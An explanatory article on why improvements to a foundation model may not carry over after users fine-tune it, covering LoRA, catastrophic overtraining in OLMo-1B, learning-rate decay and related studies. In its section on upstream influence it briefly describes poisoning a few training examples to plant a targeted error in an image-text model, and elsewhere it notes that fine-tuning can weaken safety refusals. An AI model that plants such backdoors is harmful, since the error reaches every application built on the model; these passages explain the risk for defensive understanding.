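# Why it is hard to improve a foundation model that will later be fine-tuned for specific uses

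## General models, fine-tuning, and why the builder cannot see the final product

A foundation model is a model that a developer trains once, on a broad collection of data, so that many people can later adapt it to their own uses. Large language models, which read and write text, are the best-known kind. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), more than a hundred people in a community based at Stanford University, named the class in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as the common basis from which other people make models for particular tasks.

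The builder can measure the general model, but users receive a version that a hospital or a law firm, for example, has trained further on data the builder never saw. A better general model often produces a better specialised one, but there are exceptions, and the builder is badly placed to notice them.

### From raw text to a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay. The hospital starts with a model that someone else has already trained in two stages.

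Pre-training is the first stage and by far the largest. The model processes a huge and varied collection of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the prediction error, called the loss. Researchers also report the loss as perplexity, which is the same quantity on a different scale, and lower is better for both.

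A model fresh from pre-training continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. It may answer a question with more questions. So the builder trains it again on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Instruction training uses examples of requests with good answers, and safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. These make up most of post-training.

In the last stage, the hospital's engineers gather, say, five thousand pairs of ward notes and finished summaries and continue training the model on them. Further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset is called fine-tuning. It changes the model's weights and produces a derivative of the original model. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three stages, calling the builder's two "upstream" and the user's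 one "downstream".

Instruction and safety training are technically fine-tuning too, so "base model" here means the model before whichever fine-tuning is under discussion. The hospital's base model has had both instruction and safety training, while many laboratory experiments start from a model that has had neither.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

The hospital can fine-tune the model in two main ways. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each specialised version must be stored as a complete model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each version needs its own file of about 350 gigabytes.

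*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, a method many users now choose that trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. For one such matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, full fine-tuning replaces W₀ with W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW has as many entries as W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and requires that ΔW = BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only B and A. Because B starts as all zeros, the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, and training can then change W₀ only by adding a matrix of rank at most r.

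A square matrix in GPT-3 with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 98,000 when r is 4. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix and shrank the file for each use from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted models then takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for full fine-tuning. In their tests, the adapted models performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better.

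LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well on a new task yet change the model in different ways. *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, reports a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab that, with the right settings, LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the new task using about 67 per cent of the computation. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds strong new directions to the model's weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning does not. LoRA also causes less forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities through fine-tuning, and most of the forgetting it does cause is concentrated in those new directions. Two hospitals that fine-tune the same base model by different methods could therefore get equally good discharge summaries from models that have lost different amounts of their other abilities.

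### What the builder wants and what the builder can measure

Write b for the base model and t for one of its later uses. Let Fₜ(b) be the model that results when the user behind t adapts b, with that user's own data, method and settings. Let Qₜ be the quality that matters in that use, which for the hospital means accurate and complete summaries. The builder would like to choose the b that maximises

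average over all uses t of Qₜ(Fₜ(b)).

The builder mostly observes Q(b), a general score for the model before anyone has adapted it, such as its loss on unseen text or its result on a set of public benchmarks.

The model that scores higher before fine-tuning can score lower afterward. As an invented example, suppose a builder has two candidates, A and B, and for simplicity the builder and the hospital use the same test, scored out of 100. Before fine-tuning, A scores 70 and B scores 68, so the builder releases A. After the hospital's fine-tuning, A would score 74 and B would score 76. The builder's choice was reasonable given the scores it had, but it leaves the hospital two points worse off.

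B was not necessarily the right model to release, either. If we add a hypothetical law firm whose fine-tuned versions score 75 from A and 72 from B, the averages become 74.5 for A and 74 for B, which puts A ahead. The right choice depends on which uses exist and how much each should count, and the builder knows neither at release.

The same reversal occurs in real models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters (weights) and found that a base model with slightly worse pre-training loss sometimes did better after fine-tuning. "Plasticity" in the title means how well a base model performs on a new task after being fine-tuned on it. Pre-training beyond some point can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which researchers call catastrophic overtraining.

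Broader training data sometimes makes a model adapt less well. Bommasani and colleagues cite an image experiment in which a model pre-trained only on animal photographs from the iNaturalist collection adapted better than one pre-trained on those photographs plus 750,000 other images.

Their report also states the gap mathematically. The loss after adaptation is at most the sum of two parts. One is the generalisation error, which arises because the user has only a limited number of examples, and which ordinary learning theory deals with. The other is the minimal adaptation loss, the lowest loss that any permitted adaptation of this particular base model could reach on the task. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the main missing link was an explanation of when, and why, a low pre-training loss implies a low minimal adaptation loss. In 2021 researchers had proofs for particular training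 methods, under assumptions about the data, but no general answer. In the invented example, B has the lower minimal adaptation loss for hospital work, but the pre-training loss need not reflect this.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Much of the problem is that other organisations adapt the model for purposes that nobody foresaw when the builder trained it. As a partial remedy, Bommasani and colleagues suggested testing each foundation model on a representative set of possible uses and publishing the results, much as manufacturers publish data sheets for metals and plastics. This would help with the question of which uses to expect, but less with Fₜ, because Fₜ includes the user's own choices.

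A builder who correctly predicts that hospitals will use its model still does not know how their fine-tuning will change it. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) fine-tuned ten base models on ten datasets of a thousand examples each and found that the effect of the data depended heavily on the model. Two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. In *TuneAhead* (2026), Luo, Long and colleagues fine-tuned a single instruction-trained model with 7 billion parameters more than 1,300 times. Even with the same starting model, results varied sharply with data quality and training settings, and careless runs could leave the model worse than before.

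The general score is also only a proxy for what users get. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested the usual proxy, perplexity. They made 50 variants of one 1-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned them all on the same tasks, and compared all 1,225 possible pairs. On all three groups of tasks, the model with the better perplexity before fine-tuning did worse afterwards in more than 60 per cent of pairs, which makes perplexity a less accurate guide than chance.

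Next-word perplexity may have predicted poorly partly because of the models tested. Zeng and colleagues varied the training objective, and several variants were trained to fill gaps in a text, a skill that next-word perplexity does not measure. Perplexity computed on filled gaps correctly predicted which model would do better after fine-tuning in 61 to 70 per cent of pairs. But their best predictor, a classifier that combined five indicators, was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

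Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found a much more encouraging result. They fine-tuned 61 models in the same way on each of 24 benchmarks and compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they agree on half. For models without instruction training, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the ranking after fine-tuning with a tau of 0.78, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 89 per cent of pairs in the same order.

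The difference between the two studies' results can be explained by the sizes of the models they compared. Zhang and colleagues compared models from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any sensible measure can distinguish a very large model from a very small one. The models of Zeng and colleagues were all the same size. A builder deciding between two recipes for the next release is usually also comparing similar models. The hospital's case is even less favourable because its base model has had instruction training. For such models, the tau in the larger study fell to 0.51, which means about three pairs in four were ranked correctly.

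A property can also score well at release but be easily weakened by later fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues trained small models (135 million parameters, with further runs at 1 billion) on general web text, then on text about music, and finally fine-tuned them on chemistry. They varied how much of the music text was already mixed into pre-training. The models looked nearly the same straight after the music stage, but after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music text in pre-training kept more of their musical ability. A builder who tested these models at release, before the chemistry stage, would have had no reason to prefer any of them. Safety training can be weakened in the same way. For example, a hospital's fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, a change known as safety drift.

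The builder cannot test all the derivatives because there are too many. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face's public site. Not all of them are derivatives, but *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) found roughly 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models in a July 2025 snapshot of similar size. IBM's granite-3.1 alone had eighteen children, of which five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantisations, compressed copies that store the weights less precisely.

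IBM could perhaps test eighteen models, but derived models can have derivatives of their own. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads on the site go to models at least two steps removed from the original. These figures also cover only published models. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient records has good reason to keep it private, so the builder may never learn that it exists.

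### Why upstream work still pays

The link between a foundation model and its derivatives also gives the builder unusual influence. Bommasani and colleagues observed that by 2021 nearly all the leading language systems descended from a handful of models, such as Google's BERT and T5. An improvement to one of those models could benefit the whole field at once, and a defect could harm it, since "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". That is a little too strong as a general rule, given how much fine-tuning can change, but a derivative does begin as a copy of its parent's weights. With LoRA, the original matrix W₀ remains inside every derivative, with only a small correction added to it.

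The danger from defects is clearest in security. Bommasani and colleagues describe attacks on models that match images with text, in which altering two of three million training examples was enough to plant a targeted error. An attacker who does that to a foundation model may reach every application later built on it. Bommasani and colleagues compare the model's role to that of an operating system. A secure operating system does not make every program on it secure, but it gives all of them a better start.

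Strengths also carry over. Zhang and colleagues found that after every model had received the same fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in scores across the 24 benchmarks, up from 70 per cent before. That factor rose with the amount of computation spent on pre-training. Models that adapted well to one task tended to adapt well to the others, including medicine and mathematics, so a builder who makes a substantially stronger base model can expect many unknown users to benefit. The study only covers models up to 14 billion parameters, and its evidence is stronger for large differences between models than for two-point differences like those in the A and B example.

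However, a fine-tuned version inherits from the general model only once, when it is copied. If the builder finds a flaw next year and releases a corrected model, the hospital's version keeps the old weights and the flaw until someone at the hospital repeats the fine-tuning on the new release.

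## How longer pre-training made OLMo-1B worse after fine-tuning

When to stop pre-training is one of a builder's most expensive decisions, and the general score gives almost no reason to stop early. A model's loss on unseen text usually keeps falling as the builder supplies more text, though more and more slowly. A rule from 2022 puts the most economical amount of text at about 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 1.8 trillion tokens, about 13 times the amount given by that rule, and then Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. Developers accept the extra cost because a small model trained for longer can do work that would otherwise need a larger one, and it is cheaper to run.

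In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, kept improving as a base model up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. After instruction tuning, however, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the version trained on 2.3 trillion.

### Fine-tuning saved copies of the same model

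Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints each of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber (the last two have about 7 billion parameters). Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved during pre-training, and the experiment depends on having them. Many developers keep theirs private, but the makers of these three models publish them. None of these base models had undergone instruction or safety training.

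Instruction tuning used either Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 requests with preferred answers, or 200,000 examples drawn at random from TULU, a larger mixture. Image tuning followed the LLaVA recipe, which first trains a small connector between an image model and the language model, then trains the language model to follow instructions about pictures.

The outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A rate that suits an early checkpoint may not suit a late one, so using the same rate for both could make the late one look worse than it is. The researchers therefore tried several rates for each checkpoint (seven for instruction tuning) and kept the one that gave the best result on the new task, much as a careful hospital would when fine-tuning a model for its own use.

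They then measured the model's performance on the new task and its general ability. When the task was instruction following, they used AlpacaEval, in which a larger language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one. They measured general ability with ten common benchmarks covering reasoning, common sense and factual questions.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved on every benchmark with more pre-training. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token version and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint, from halfway through pre-training.

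Image tuning gave a more mixed result. OLMo-1B's score on questions about pictures kept rising with more pre-training, so the last checkpoint was still the best choice for a user who cared only about pictures. But later checkpoints lost more of their text abilities during tuning. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, the loss was so large that longer pre-training lowered the tuned model's score.

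| Model | Pre-training at the checkpoints tested | Tokens per parameter at the last one | Effect of longer pre-training after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens | about 3,000 | Instruction tuning: worse on the new task and on general benchmarks beyond about 2.5 trillion. Image tuning: worse on some general benchmarks only |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08 to 3.9 trillion tokens | about 560 | No overtraining seen up to 3 trillion |
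| LLM360-Amber | 0.12 to 1.3 trillion tokens | about 190 | Charts only, with no result stated in words |

The finding is therefore narrower than the paper's introduction suggests in saying that the effect appears "consistently across a range of models and tasks". Springer and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo did not show the effect up to 3 trillion tokens, but they left that sentence out of the conference version.

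The 7-billion-parameter models may not have trained for long enough to reach a turning point. OLMo-1B's last checkpoint had processed about five times as many tokens per parameter as OLMo-2-7B's. If the turning point depends only on tokens per parameter, which these experiments do not establish, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach it at 17 to 18 trillion tokens. Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes fairly close to the same ratio.

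Even for OLMo-1B, the evidence is thin. Only one of the six checkpoints was trained on more than 2.4 trillion tokens, so the decline appears at a single point in a single pre-training run, though on two instruction datasets. The amount of training is also confounded with the learning rate, which builders usually lower during pre-training. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint was trained on more text and had also reached a lower learning rate, and learning-rate decay could itself make a model less adaptable.

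### Small models and random noise

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset. They lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run, so models of the same size differed only in how long they had trained. The main results come from the 30-million-parameter models, which are less than one-thirtieth the size of OLMo-1B.

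Before fine-tuning these models, the researchers ran a simpler test by adding random noise to the weights. They set the noise in each layer to between 0.25 and 4 per cent of the spread that layer's weights had before any training, so at each strength, long-trained and short-trained models received the same amount of noise. They then measured how much perplexity on C4 text had risen.

The same noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. It's closely related to sharpness, or how steeply a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly, but they found that sharpness alone underestimates the damage from larger changes.

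Growing sensitivity does not by itself make longer training a bad idea, because the base model is improving at the same time. The result depends on which of the two is moving faster. Here is an invented example (lower perplexity is better):

| Pre-training, in billions of tokens | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before noise | 40 | 34 | 31 | 30 |
| Rise caused by the noise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
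| Perplexity after noise | 41 | 36 | 35 | 38 |

The base model improves in every column, but by less each time, while the damage keeps growing. Perplexity after noise falls until 64 billion tokens and then rises, giving the U-shaped curve that Springer and colleagues found in their real models. They also found that stronger noise moves the turning point earlier. If the noise in this example had added 3, 8, 16 and 32 instead, the lowest perplexity after noise would have been at 32 billion tokens.

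This may also be why a builder can miss the problem. The same base model may be well past the turning point for a user who changes it a lot, but may never reach it for a user who changes it only slightly.

### Choosing the learning rate for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not change weights at random, so the noise test could have been misleading. Springer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including school mathematics, Python code and several classification tasks. At first they held the learning rate fixed. This was comparable to adding a fixed amount of noise, because they had found that fine-tuning at a given rate moved the weights roughly the same distance however long the model had been pre-trained.

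With a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to models that had been pre-trained for longer. As pre-training increased, the fine-tuned models' perplexity on general web text first fell and then rose. The rise began earlier with larger learning rates. When the learning rate was large enough, performance on the new task also got worse beyond some amount of pre-training.

In practice nobody is stuck with a fixed learning rate. A user who finds that a long-trained model is fragile can fine-tune it in smaller steps. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly the best learning rate for the new task falls as pre-training gets longer:

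- If the best rate stays the same, later models take the full damage, and both the new task and general ability eventually get worse.
- If the best rate falls slowly, the new task can keep improving while general ability declines.
- If the best rate falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the greater sensitivity, and longer pre-training helps on both counts.

All three cases occurred, more or less, among the six tasks that Springer and colleagues report most fully for the 30-million-parameter models, even after they chose the best learning rate for each one. General ability eventually declined when they fine-tuned on mathematics, Python code and film reviews. Both measures declined with RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They list no decline for SIQA, which has questions about social situations. TREC, which involves sorting questions by type, fits none of the three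 cases, because they list a decline on the new task but not on general text.

A user can also pick a learning rate below the best one, which delays the loss of general ability but teaches the model less. The hospital might have to accept slightly worse discharge summaries to keep a model that can still answer a question about drug doses. It would have to test both abilities to know about this trade-off.

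### A network simple enough to solve

To explain why longer training can make a model more fragile, Springer and colleagues analyze a very simple network, where they can calculate the effect exactly or almost exactly.

The network has to learn a matrix A, a fixed table of numbers with d rows and d columns, that turns each input into the correct output. Any such matrix breaks down into d independent features, each with a strength called a singular value. The strengths are labeled s₁, s₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The network has two layers, the matrices W₁ and W₂, and its output comes from their product, W₁W₂. Earlier mathematical work had shown that such a network, starting from very small weights, learns the features one at a time, strongest first.

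The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of W₁W₂ and those of A. It equals the sum of the squared strengths of the features the network has not yet learned. Learning the nth feature, which has strength sₙ, therefore lowers the loss by sₙ².

Now add independent random noise with variance g² to every entry of both layers. A feature that the network has learned has weights in both layers, and the noise in one layer gets multiplied by the feature's weights in the other. On average this adds dg²sₙ to the loss for each layer, or 2dg²sₙ in total. A feature that the network has not learned has no such weights, so it adds nothing. Learning the nth feature thus changes the loss after noise by

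2dg²sₙ − sₙ² = (2dg² − sₙ)sₙ.

Springer and colleagues prove that the change is at least this large. It is exactly this large when the two layers share the strength of each feature equally.

The formula is negative when sₙ is greater than 2dg², meaning that learning the feature helps, and positive when sₙ is smaller, meaning that it hurts. The benefit of a feature grows with the square of its strength, but the harm grows only in proportion to its strength. The weak features, which the network learns last, therefore do more harm than good.

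Suppose the five strengths are 4, 2, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4, d is 5, and g² is 0.1, which makes 2dg² equal to 1. The loss after noise, shown below, includes a constant 1.25 from the noise in one layer multiplying the noise in the other.

| Features learned | Strength of the newest | Loss before noise | Change in loss after noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 23.05 | – | 24.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.05 | −12.00 | 12.30 |
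| 2 | 2 | 3.05 | −2.00 | 10.30 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.80 | −0.75 | 9.55 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | +0.16 | 9.71 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.00 | +0.24 | 9.95 |

A builder who looks only at the loss before noise would train until the network had learned all five features and scored perfectly, but one who accounted for the noise would stop after three. If we halve g² to 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.5, so learning the fourth feature helps but learning the fifth still does harm. This matches the experiments with the small language models, where weaker noise delayed the turning point.

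### What the fine-tuning theorems assume

Springer and colleagues also analyse fine-tuning in this network. The new task is another matrix made of the same features but with different strengths, where fₙ is the new strength of the nth feature. Fine-tuning moves the strength of that feature from sₙ to fₙ if the network learned it in pre-training, and otherwise leaves the strength at zero.

On the original task, then, a feature that the network learned and then moved leaves an error of (fₙ − sₙ)², and a feature it never learned leaves sₙ². Suppose the new task requires a strength of 2 for the fourth feature from the example, whose original strength is 0.8. This feature would leave an error of 1.44 if the network had learned it and then moved it to 2, but only 0.64 if pre-training had stopped before the network learned it, so the longer pre-training would have done harm. If the new task required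 only 1.2, the error after learning and moving the feature would be 0.16, and the longer pre-training would have helped. In this idealised arithmetic, learning a feature does harm when the new task requires more than twice its original strength.

Springer and colleagues' theorems assume that the new task requires features at more than their original strength. To prove that fine-tuning does more damage with each extra feature learned, they assume this of every feature after the first. To prove that the loss on the original task rises with longer pre-training, they assume that from some point on the new task requires every later feature at more than a sufficiently large multiple of its original strength, and that nothing holds the weights near their starting values. They call catastrophic overtraining "inevitable" under those conditions, but it is not inevitable in general. A new task that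 requires the late features at about their original strength, or less, does not meet the conditions.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained network reduces the harm to the original task, but makes the network fit the new task less well. If the penalty has the same weight as the new task, the feature in the example ends up at 1.4, halfway between its pre-trained value and the value that fits the new task. Its error on the original task is then 0.36, which is lower than if the network had never learned the feature. Its error on the new task is also 0.36, whereas full fine-tuning would have left none.

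The theorems are about the original task. If there is no penalty, longer pre-training can only help the simple network on the new task, because fine-tuning adjusts existing features and cannot add missing ones. So the theory offers a reason for OLMo-1B's losses on general benchmarks, but not for its lower score on AlpacaEval, the task it had just been fine-tuned for.

### Moving gradually to the new task

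Ordinary fine-tuning changes the training objective all at once, from predicting general web text to learning only from the hospital's notes. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) suspected that this sudden switch causes much of the damage and tested a gradual one on the same model.

Their method, loss smoothing, trains on a blend of the two losses:

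(1 − a) × pre-training loss + a × new loss.

The weight a rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, and then training continues as ordinary fine-tuning. This is meant to make the early updates serve the old task as well as the new one, since they could otherwise overwrite a lot of useful structure.

Patil and colleagues took OLMo-1B checkpoints with different amounts of pre-training and fine-tuned them on Anthropic-HH and TULU, using three learning rates and three runs for each setting. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance declined as pre-training got longer, confirming what Springer and colleagues had found on the same model. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or rose. The best single result on TULU came from the last checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. Mixing a constant share of old data into fine-tuning also reduced the decline.

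They looked for the reason in a much simpler setting, a small image classifier that had to relearn the same pictures with the labels shuffled. In principle, only the last layer needs to change. Ordinary training changed the whole network, while loss smoothing concentrated the change in the last layer and left the layer before it much closer to its earlier state. They also ruled out that smoothing merely acts like a lower learning rate at the start.

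A late checkpoint can therefore be worse for a user who fine-tunes in the ordinary way but better for one who switches to fine-tuning gradually. As with the hospital and the law firm, no single choice is best for both.

Loss smoothing also requires a sample of the pre-training text, or a good substitute, so that the hospital can compute the pre-training loss. Most users have neither, because a download of the weights doesn't include them. The method takes extra computation at the start. In the image experiments, smoothing for too long made the model worse at the new task.

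### Brain signals, particle jets and wings

Longer pre-training might also hurt foundation models other than language models. Two studies from other fields report something similar, although the cause may be different.

*LaBraM at Scale* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Microsoft Research Asia, is about models of EEG, the brain's electrical activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. One model, Atom-L, has 46 million parameters and trained on nearly 50,000 hours of recordings. Between the 29th and the 49th pass through the data, its pre-training loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, but its average accuracy after fine-tuning on 23 tasks, such as sleep staging and emotion recognition, fell from 59.05 to 57.07 per cent. Another model of the same size, trained on a larger collection, also lost about two points and did worse on 16 of the 23 tasks.

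Some of that gap may be luck, because the researchers picked the 29th pass as the best of several after seeing the fine-tuned scores. Accuracy also sometimes fell without any fine-tuning of the model's weights. In one test the researchers kept a smaller EEG model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. With longer pre-training, accuracy dropped from 52.98 to 51.71 per cent even though the pre-training loss improved. Sensitivity to weight changes during fine-tuning can't explain that drop, because the model's weights stayed fixed while the classifier was trained. These models saw the same recordings dozens of times in pre-training and may have begun to memorise them, which would be a different problem from the one in OLMo-1B.

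In the EEG study, the researchers also fitted a curve to 12 results and estimated that accuracy after fine-tuning peaks at about 22,000 hours of recordings for a model with 5.8 million parameters and at about 40,000 hours for one with 46 million. This fits the idea that larger models can use more data before their accuracy after fine-tuning starts to fall, though two sizes are limited evidence. Larger models also did better after full fine-tuning in all three of the study's data collections.

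In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 51-million-parameter model on 100 million simulated jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in machines such as the Large Hadron Collider. They then fine-tuned a series of its checkpoints to identify jets that come from top quarks. The fine-tuned models' performance peaked well before pre-training had converged and then levelled off or dropped.

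They fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small ups and downs between neighbouring checkpoints don't mean much. Over the whole of pre-training, the general score was still a good guide. The correlation between pre-training loss and loss after fine-tuning was 0.96 for a model that had learned only to classify jets and 0.90 for one that had also learned to generate them. The problem appeared only late in pre-training, when builders decide when to stop.

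A user who avoided pre-trained models for fear of overtraining would usually lose far more than the 2 or 3 per cent that OLMo-1B lost. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model on nearly 30,000 simulations of air flowing over simplified wings, then fine-tuned it on 450 simulations of more detailed variations on a single NASA design. Its error in predicting the flow over the wing's surface was 0.36 per cent, 84 per cent lower than that of a model trained on the new task from scratch, which implies an error of about 2.3 per cent without pre-training. The study compared a pre-trained model with one that had no pre-training, so it doesn't show whether still more pre-training would have helped or hurt.

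### Larger models

None of these experiments comes near the scale of today's leading models. The largest language models tested have 7 billion parameters, and at that size Springer and colleagues saw no overtraining in OLMo with up to 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. In the conference version of their paper, they ran even the noise test, which needs much less compute than fine-tuning, only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

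The available evidence does not clearly show whether longer pre-training also makes larger models worse after fine-tuning. Leading models train on a great deal of text, but they also have many more parameters, and the EEG estimate suggests that larger models reach the turning point later. Springer and colleagues mention a 2024 translation study by Isik and colleagues, which did not find that longer pre-training worsened performance after fine-tuning. However, they expect the effect to become more of a problem for small models that developers train for a very long time to keep running costs down. Those are often the models that a hospital can afford to fine-tune and run on its own machines.

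Outsiders cannot easily answer the question because the test requires checkpoints from late in pre-training, which developers of leading commercial models rarely release. The developers already have these checkpoints and could run the test themselves. Fine-tuning a few checkpoints on a range of tasks would cost very little compared with the pre-training run.

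## Training choices that weaken the base model and strengthen the fine-tuned one

Besides the length of pre-training, builders make other choices that affect fine-tuning: how large the training steps should be, how strongly to shrink the weights during training, and when to introduce each kind of data. For each of these, researchers have found settings that can make the base model slightly worse and the fine-tuned model better. Most explanations start from how steeply the loss rises when fine-tuning changes the weights.

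### Distance and curvature

Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's weights from w to w + D, where D lists a small change for every weight. Forgetting can then be measured as the rise in the pre-training loss, L(w + D) − L(w). Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point from its slope and curvature there:

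L(w + D) ≈ L(w) + g·D + ½ DᵀHD.

Here g is the gradient, meaning the slope of the loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, meaning how quickly the slope changes in each direction. After long pre-training the model is near the bottom of a valley, where the slope is close to zero. The term g·D is therefore small, and most of the rise comes from the last term. Dividing DᵀHD by the squared length of D gives the curvature of the loss along D, so

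forgetting ≈ ½ × (squared length of D) × (curvature along D).

If the squared distance moved is 0.04 and the curvature is 10, the loss rises by ½ × 0.04 × 10 = 0.2. If the curvature is 2, the same movement raises the loss by only 0.04. The user can largely control the distance, for example by fine-tuning in small steps, and the builder can try to reduce the curvature.

A flatter model can be the better choice even if it starts out worse. If the model with curvature 10 has a loss of 2.00 before fine-tuning and the one with curvature 2 has a loss of 2.05, then after a change of squared length 0.04 their losses are 2.20 and 2.09, and the flatter model is ahead. After a change of squared length 0.01, their losses are 2.05 and 2.06, and the sharper model is still slightly better. The two break even at 0.0125, so which model the builder should release depends on how much its users will change it.

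The approximation holds only for small changes. Watts and colleagues checked it on models with 60 million parameters, fine-tuned on code. It was accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was low. At higher rates, and for models with more pre-training, it usually predicted more forgetting than they observed. In Springer and colleagues' noise tests, by contrast, large changes did more damage than sharpness alone predicted.

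The builder also doesn't know D. The curvature of the loss differs from one direction to another, and fine-tuning on a hospital's ward notes may move the weights in a direction that nobody measured. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the curvature in the steepest direction, the sum of the curvatures over all weights, or the damage from adding random noise to the weights. The loss can be flat on average and still be steep in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights.

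### Lowering the learning rate late in pre-training

Most builders lower the learning rate as pre-training goes on, a practice often called decay or annealing. Large steps keep overshooting the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape. Smaller steps let the model settle into the valley, which improves the loss, but they also let it settle into narrower valleys.

We can see why from a model with a single weight, x, and a loss of ½cx², where c is the curvature. The slope is cx, so one step with learning rate η changes the weight from x to x − ηcx, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 − ηc. The weight gets closer to the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηc is between −1 and 1, so c must be below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In a valley with curvature 30, each step would multiply x by −2 and move the weight further from the minimum. If the builder lowers the rate to 0.01, the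 limit rises to 200 and each step multiplies x by 0.7, so the weight settles into the same valley.

In real networks trained by plain gradient descent, the steepest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stay near that value. Language models use more complicated training methods, and there is no proof that they behave the same way. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for signs of this pattern in the published checkpoints of five language models. They added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. On a model with 14 million parameters, small enough to calculate the true curvature, this measure rose and fell with the curvature.

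The most informative models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion. Their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end, which separates the effect of training on more text from the effect of lowering the rate. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant, then rose steeply once the developers started lowering the rate.

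Rofin and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pre-training on Anthropic-HH, for 500 steps each, and tested them on six general benchmarks. In SmolLM3, forgetting jumped when the developers had begun to lower the learning rate, and the model's internal representations started to change more during fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues concluded that overtraining comes from learning-rate decay rather than from the amount of text alone. If that's right, OLMo-1B's decline may have been due more to learning-rate decay at the end of its pre-training than to the length of that training.

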